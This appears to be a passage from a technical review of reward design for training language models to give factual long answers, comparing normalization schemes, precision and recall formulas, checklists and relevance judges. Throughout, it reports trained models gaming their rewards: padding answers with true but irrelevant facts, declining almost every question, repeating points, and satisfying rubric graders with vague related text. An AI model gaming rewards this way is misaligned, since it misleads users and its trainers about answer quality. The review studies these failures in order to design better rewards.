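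Products and gates, by contrast, have already merged the quantities into one number. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, GDPO's advantages are proportional to GRPO's. A designer could pass precision and recall to GDPO as two rewards, but that would replace the product with a weighted sum. Similarly, if passing the floor and giving detail are separate rewards, an answer can earn credit for detail without passing the floor.

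### Which combinations look the same

Liu and colleagues' main argument for GDPO is that GRPO makes different combinations of rewards indistinguishable. Suppose a group has two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all give the same pair of advantages, even though passing both tests is better than passing one. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, totals of 0 and 2 give advantages twice as large as totals of 0 and 1, but 0 and 1 still give the same advantages as 1 and 2. GDPO also doubles the advantages when one answer passes both tests and the other passes neither.

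The argument is weaker for answers in the same group. A designer who chooses a sum has already decided that a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.3 is as good as 0.7 with 0.5, so giving both answers the same advantage loses no distinction the designer wanted to keep. GDPO also reduces each answer to one number, so it produces ties too, and which answers tie depends on how widely each score varies within the group.

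GDPO doesn't break every tie in the summed reward. Suppose two of three answers pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. With equal weights, each answer's two normalized rewards cancel, so all three advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues give this example but write that the advantages would not be zero, although this result follows from their own formula. GDPO does separate tied answers when the two rewards have different spreads within the group. If one of four answers passes only the first test, two pass only the second and one passes neither, the answer with the rarer success gets an advantage of +0.73 and the two that passed the second test get +0.42 each.

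### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. The figures are averages over five runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0% probably reflects the different scales of the rewards. When a group's answers differ only in format, the division scales this small difference up to a size comparable with differences in other groups. Without the division, much larger differences in correctness on other questions can outweigh the format signal. On the 3B model, GDPO beat GRPO by only 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

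The mathematics experiments used one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward was easier to earn. With either method, the 1.5B model earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on a 7B model. The number of answers over the limit clearly increased only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

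Liu and colleagues then changed the length reward so that only correct answers could receive it. The table shows the 7B model's results on AIME, a set of competition problems.

| Length reward | Method | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
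| For short, correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Adding the condition improved accuracy about as much as changing the method did, but it also let more answers run long. It made the weight's effect more predictable, since lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers. Changing the structure of a reward may therefore work where changing its weights does not. However, the differences were much smaller on easier problems, and Liu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for mathematics.

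For factual answers, the conditional design would be precision plus a detail term that counts only above a precision floor. If every answer in a group falls below the floor, the model could still learn from any differences in their precision, which a hard floor alone would not allow.

### A test with precision and recall

Most of these experiments concern tool calls, mathematics, code or translation, so they provide only indirect evidence about long factual answers. The closest test is *BalCapRL*, in which Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe images. One reward measured precision, the share of a caption's claims that were correct and referred to something a person could point to in the image. Another measured recall, the share of a reference caption's claims that the new caption covered, and a third scored the quality of the writing. DCScore is a benchmark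 for correctness and completeness.

| Training | DCScore | Caption length compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | – |
| Rewards added before normalization | 38.0 | 27% shorter |
| Each reward normalized separately | 52.0 | 55% longer |
| Separate normalization, no length condition | 39.0 | 38% shorter |

Adding the rewards before comparing captions within each group produced shorter and worse captions. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine distinctions between rewards, but the effective weights could also explain it. If precision varied more than recall within groups, it would have dominated the sum and favored short captions. Ye and colleagues don't report how much precision and recall varied within groups, which would settle the question.

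The last row shows that separate normalization alone did not prevent short captions. In the full method, a caption earned the writing reward only if its length was between half and twice that of the reference. Without this condition, captions became even shorter than with the ordinary sum. An upper limit alone didn't help, so the lower limit seems to have prevented the collapse in length.

### Assigning rewards to parts of an answer

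All of these methods give every word in an answer the same advantage. If the Marta Vellin biography scores above its group's average, training makes all of it more likely, including the unsupported claim that she studied in Leiden.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, keep GDPO's separate advantages but direct each one toward the tokens it concerns. Their method, MRTPO, has the model process its own answer twice, first with the information that all the verifiers use, such as a required format or a reference solution, and then without one verifier's information. It treats the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most as the most relevant to that verifier's reward. It distributes half of the reward's advantage according to relevance and spreads the other half evenly across the tokens.

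A 7B model trained with MRTPO averaged 73.2% accuracy at writing database queries, compared with 71.6% for GDPO. Shuffling the relevance weights within each answer lowered this to 71.0%, so the gain depended on assigning credit to the right parts of the answer. Gains were larger on one instruction-following test, at 2.4 and 3.2 points for two models. Each training prompt for that task had five to thirteen separate rewards. Training steps took 10% to 20% longer with MRTPO.

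For long answers, MRTPO seems best suited to checklists, since every answer in a group is graded on the same items and each item could be a separate reward. It is less suited to overall precision. If an answer is more precise than its group's average, its precision advantage is positive, and MRTPO could give extra credit to a false date in it because dates are relevant to precision.

Separating true claims from false ones requires a verdict for each claim. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extracts the facts in a model's reasoning, traces each to the words that state it, and scores it from −1 for contradicted to 1 for supported. The score can reverse the direction of the update for those words. The score has less effect when removing the most relevant evidence hardly changes the verdict, to limit damage from verifier errors. The method averaged 25.4 on four hallucination tests, compared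 with 24.4 when the researchers spread the facts' credit over whole sentences. The tests used question answering, so they don't show how the method would affect the detail in a long answer.

Such a method could also change the inclusion threshold. If the verifier is perfect and its verdict fully determines the update, training makes a claim's words more likely on average when the claim has more than a 50% chance of being true, however precise the rest of the answer is. A reward that adds one point per supported claim and subtracts one per unsupported claim has the same threshold.

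Missing detail is harder to penalize at particular words, because an omitted claim has none. MRTPO can sometimes place the penalty where the missing content should have been, such as on the opening token when required quotation marks are absent. But Zhai and colleagues note that a reward for length has no such location and must be spread evenly. They have not tested rewards that depend on a language model's judgment.

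## Why no formula on claim counts stops true but irrelevant padding

Most of the formulas compared so far measure detail by counting supported claims, and they count every true statement, even if it doesn't help answer the question. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model in training answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and many supported claims, but the reader learned almost nothing about Wildes. Different weights, caps or floors would not have solved the problem.

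### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The reward depends on an answer only through S, the number of supported claims, and T, the number of all claims.
2. The verifier accepts a true filler claim just as it accepts a true claim that helps the reader.
3. An added claim that turns out to be supported never leaves the reward lower than one that turns out to be unsupported, and usually leaves it higher.
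4. The model is surer of filler than of most useful details.

Write the reward as f(S, T). By the first two premises, a true claim moves the answer to f(S + 1, T + 1) whether it is useful or not. If the claim is false, the answer moves to f(S, T + 1). After adding a claim with probability p of being true, the expected reward is therefore

p × f(S + 1, T + 1) + (1 − p) × f(S, T + 1)

By the third premise, this usually rises with p and never falls. So a filler claim that is certain to be true scores at least as well as a useful claim that is 75% likely to be true, whatever the formula.

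A designer could still choose a formula that doesn't rise when an answer gains a true claim. That would remove the reward for filler, but also for useful detail, which the detail term is meant to encourage.

The fourth premise is empirical, but it seems safe to assume for obscure subjects. General facts about immigration law appear in far more documents than facts about one attorney's career.

### The argument applied to each formula

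Of the 40 candidate claims, the 20 most likely to be true should include 17 true ones. Each of the next ten useful claims has a 50% chance of being true. The table compares stopping at 20 claims, adding those ten, and adding ten filler claims that are certain to be true. Except in the last row, the scores use the expected number of supported claims.

| Formula | Stop at 20 | Add ten useful claims | Add ten filler claims |
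|---|---|---|---|
| Plain precision | 0.850 | 0.733 | 0.900 |
| Smoothed precision plus 0.2 × log(1 + S) | 1.388 | 1.337 | 1.537 |
| Points, c = 2 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 21.0 |
| Precision × S | 14.5 | 16.1 | 24.3 |
| F1, K = 20 | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.947 |
| S if precision is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 17.0 | 0 | 27.0 |
| All-true reward (chance of passing) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Filler gives the highest score in every row except the last, where it makes no difference. Under the precision floor, it also lets a response include more guesses and still meet the floor. Adjustable multipliers and separate normalization don't prevent this, because the terms they combine still depend only on S and T.

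Capped recall stops rising at K supported claims, but true filler beyond K still raises F1 by raising precision, unless the verifier already accepts every claim in the answer. With K at 20, an answer with 24 supported and 6 unsupported claims has an F1 of 0.889. Adding ten true filler claims raises it to 0.919.

The cap can make matters worse, because filler can take up some of the 20 places that useful claims could fill. An answer made up of only 20 filler claims that are certain to be true gets an F1 of 1, while the best answer from the pool gets about 0.87. Adding a useful but uncertain claim to the filler would lower the expected score. A length limit has a similar effect, because it restricts the amount of text without favoring the useful part. Chen and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that recites the same Wikipedia article for every question.

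Real training rarely goes that far. A model can learn only from answers it happens to write, and a penalty for drifting from the original model keeps its behavior close to what it was. We can deduce which answers the reward favors, but we need experiments to measure how far training moves a model toward them.

### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods for making models more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, FAITH, the method by Chen and colleagues at Meta, and KnowRL, which trains models to reason about short factual questions. The researchers first rebuilt each method in its original setup, but none reproduced in full.

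FLAME's factuality gain replicated, with a biography FActScore of 54.2 compared with the published 47.9. But its claim to improve factuality without reducing helpfulness did not replicate. The FLAME model won 37.7% of comparisons with a conventionally trained model, compared with the published 51.2%. Substitute reward models and a newer judge may explain part of that gap.

KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. In four of five retraining runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of questions. KnowRL's released model showed the published gain on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but the SimpleQA score leaves out questions that the model declines. On 500 questions, the share that it declined rose from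 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

For a fair comparison, Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and tested the results with the same prompts and verifier. They calculated precision before and after removing claims that a language model had labelled irrelevant to the prompt.

| Model | Biographies, precision | After relevance filter | Alpaca-Fact, precision | After relevance filter |
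|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.618 | 0.491 |
| FLAME | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.621 | 0.500 |
| FactAlign | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.598 | 0.484 |
| KnowRL | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.582 | 0.471 |
| Meta method | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.624 | 0.471 |
| FAITH | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.101 | 0.097 |

No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model, and only two improvements were statistically significant. FAITH raised filtered precision on biographies by giving answers of about three words. The Meta method raised filtered F1 on biographies by 0.017, but this gain lost significance when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with the Meta method and to 17.0% with FAITH.

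Filler appeared in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies, depending on the method, but in only one of FAITH's. Filtering it out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for the models that gave long answers.

The untrained model padded too, so these figures don't show that the rewards created the filler. On biographies, it lost 6.8 points after filtering, more than any trained model did. The argument fits better on Alpaca-Fact, where the Meta method had the highest precision before filtering but lost the most (15.3 points) and ended below the untrained model. Still, this is one short training run.

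### How the reward rises with filler

Amatya and colleagues also plotted each biography's Meta reward against its number of filler claims. The average reward rose with filler, both in a first run without the relevance term and in a rerun with it. In the rerun, the term added only about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3.

Several answers from the first run resemble the one about Leon Wildes. In response to a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information and explained what garden designers do. For a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple, and for Rangi Te Kanawa, it gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. The smoothed precision of these answers was 0.93, 0.84 and 0.67, while the average precision of the method's biographies was about 0.34.

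A bonus of 0.1 for relevance cannot close a gap of that size. The gap is probably widest on obscure subjects, where an honest attempt contains many errors. "I don't know" makes no claims and scores zero, so the formula rewards the model for adding a page of general facts after it.

Repetition can also raise the count. In one biography, the verifier separately credited two nearly identical statements that the subject was a community leader. In another, it counted bare song titles as supported claims.

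### Checking the checkers

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, which helps to show how far to trust these automatic labels. They labelled 50 claims from each of the six models without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the verdicts about web evidence, and where they agreed, their verdict matched the verifier's 84% of the time. Most of the verifier's mistakes were claims it wrongly rejected, so measured precision is probably too low, if anything.

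The relevance labels were correct for 99% of the claims the filter kept but only 55% of those it removed. The filter therefore overstates the loss from irrelevance. If the same error rates held across the whole benchmark, the losses would shrink to roughly 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on Alpaca-Fact. This correction is rough because the researchers chose the sample to balance the different labels.

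The experiment was also limited to one model with eight billion parameters, and it trained only small add-on components called adapters, not the whole model. Each method had a single training run on the common model, and the Meta method got only about a tenth of its published training. The evidence for filler is stronger than the evidence that the methods don't work, because Chen and colleagues also found less relevant facts after full training.

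### Judging relevance

To stop filler, a reward must violate the first or second premise, so that a true but irrelevant claim changes the reward differently from a useful one. The most direct way is to have a language model judge relevance. The relevance bonus raised the win rate in Chen and colleagues' full-length runs but had no measurable benefit in the much shorter reproduction.

A judge can instead label each claim for relevance, and the designer then has to decide how to count the irrelevant ones. Suppose the Marta Vellin biography, with six supported claims out of eight, gains the four filler claims about Aarhus, Leiden, Jutland and mosses. If the program deletes irrelevant claims before counting, precision stays at 0.75, and filler neither helps nor hurts. If the program keeps them in the total but gives them no credit, precision falls to 0.50, and the model has a reason to avoid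 them.

The second option is stronger, but it also punishes the model for every mistake the judge makes. With a judge like the one in the audit, nearly half of the penalized claims could be relevant. The older SAFE pipeline included a relevance check, but according to Amatya and colleagues, VERISCORE's developers objected that it discarded many claims worth verifying. Relevance can also be a matter of taste, since some readers of a biography would welcome a sentence on the history of Aarhus.

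### Checklists and nuggets

Another way is to decide in advance what a good answer should contain. In *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) define informativeness in terms of nuggets, small pieces of information that an answer should convey, which they check across several sources. If the nuggets concern Leon Wildes, a fact about immigration law adds nothing to the reward. They report that their method, RioRAG, improved both factual recall and faithfulness to the sources.

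If the reward also includes plain precision, filler still raises the reward through that term. With equal weights on coverage and precision, the ten filler claims in the table above would leave coverage unchanged and raise precision from 0.85 to 0.90, adding 0.025 to the reward.

If the reward is coverage alone, extra text carries no penalty. A sentence with a 2% chance of meeting a criterion worth 0.05 raises the expected reward by 0.001. The model has no access to the checklist during training, so its best strategy is to mention anything that might be on it.

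In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with checklists of weighted criteria, then had three frontier models regrade its answers. When the cheap model GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers, it increasingly gave credit that the three frontier models would not. Among the medical criteria that it newly counted as met, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. One common mistake was to accept an answer that touched on the right topic without making the required point, so filler on a related subject can earn credit.

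A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, kept this share between 15% and 21% on medical prompts, with no upward trend. But better grading did not make the answers better overall. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports from the same work that the checklist grader preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the checklist preferred the original on 78.4%. Ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the checklist weight was on things an answer should include, and a stock line such as advice to see a doctor could easily satisfy some of them.

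*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the checklist at each training step, so that a model can't settle on a template that satisfies the whole list. This should help against tricks aimed at particular criteria. It probably does less against length, because if most items on the checklist reward including information, most items in a random sample will too.

Designers can also penalize sentences that meet no criterion. Ryu and colleagues do this by counting only necessary and correct sentences toward precision, so their reward depends on how reliably a grader can identify which sentences are necessary.

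### Partial credit for extra details

A strict checklist gives no credit for a useful detail that its writer forgot. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for a compromise when training a model to describe videos, in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*. Their program splits a caption into claims, checks each against the video, and matches the supported ones to claims in a reference caption. A match earns full credit, and a true detail that isn't in the reference earns half.

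Let M be the number of matched claims, E the number of extra true ones and N the number of claims in the reference. Within each category of claim, the two scores are

precision = (M + 0.5E)/T

recall = (M + 0.5e)/(N + 0.5e), where e is the smaller of E and N − M

The reward weights precision at 0.7 and recall at 0.3, and a further term penalizes length. Without the limit on e, recall would approach 1 as a caption added extra details. Gao and colleagues found that the model could then exploit recall by adding correct but redundant details.

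Half credit discourages filler only in accurate captions. An extra true claim adds 0.5 to the numerator of precision and 1 to the denominator, so it raises precision whenever precision is below 0.5. The table shows the effect of adding ten true claims to each of two 20-claim captions, with a 20-claim reference and no length penalty.

| Caption | Matched | Extra true | Unsupported | Reward before | Reward after |
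|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Inaccurate | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The untrained model's biographies in Amatya and colleagues' test had an average precision of 0.35, so half credit would still have encouraged padding in many of them. Giving less credit for extra details would reduce that risk, but it would also make the score depend more on the reference caption. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote the reference captions, and anything it overlooked counted as a minor detail.

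Training raised the captioner's precision from 33.4% to 48.2% on one benchmark, while recall fell from 38.3% to 36.3%. On another benchmark, coverage rose from 71.5% to 78.6%. Training included an imitation stage before the reinforcement learning, so these changes can't all be attributed to the reward.

### Repetition and copying

Even a more selective count can be easy to inflate. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers and explain which is better. Part of the reward measured how well the criticisms in the explanation matched a human's. When recall was the measure, the models learned to write too many criticisms. The reward rose, but scores on separate benchmarks fell.

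Recall had looked like a good choice beforehand, because the most accurate combination in a test on 49 labelled examples used it. A measure can thus work well on answers a model has already written but badly once the model trains on that measure.

The researchers switched to F1 and compared only the main criticisms. In long training runs, the models then began to repeat criticisms. Repeating a correct point probably raised precision by making wrong points a smaller share of the total, much as filler does. In response, the researchers told the grader to check for repetition first.

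Models that answer from supplied documents can take an equivalent shortcut by copying the text. Pham and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting a penalty for copied text from the reward when they trained Qwen3.5-9B. On the ASQA questions, the copied share of the text fell from 39% to 12%, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. The share of vacuous sentences, which the question alone supports, rose from 21.5% to 67.4%. An example would be "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

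Their own remedy gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of it consists of passages copied word for word.
- The question alone doesn't support it.
- The documents do support it.

Training then compares each sentence with the other sentences sampled for the same question, so an empty sentence gets no extra reward for appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five test sets, this lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported sentences by 46%. Two judges rated the answers about as good as the original models' answers.

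The tests also have gaps. A close paraphrase counts as original writing, although the trained models produced fewer near-copies than the untrained ones in 17 of 20 comparisons. The trained models also declined to answer less often, even when the documents didn't contain the answer. A new sentence about immigration law would pass all three tests if the documents discussed the subject, because none of them checks whether the sentence answers the question.

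### Whether the formula still matters

When the problem is padding, designers should mostly concentrate on what to count rather than on the formula. As long as filler and useful claims count the same, changing the formula can only change how much the model pads.

The claim that the formula matters less than how precision is measured goes too far for guessing and vagueness. Ryu and colleagues varied both choices on the same medical prompts, which allows a rough comparison. Final F1 scores spanned 3.8 points across precision measures and 5.8 points across formulas, so the formula mattered slightly more by F1. But win rates varied widely with the precision measure, so readers might notice that choice more than the F1 scores suggest.

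Even with a perfect relevance judge, the formula would still set how confident the model must be before stating a relevant claim. If all 40 candidates in the pool were relevant and K were 100, F1 would be highest for an answer that stated all 40, including about 15 false ones.
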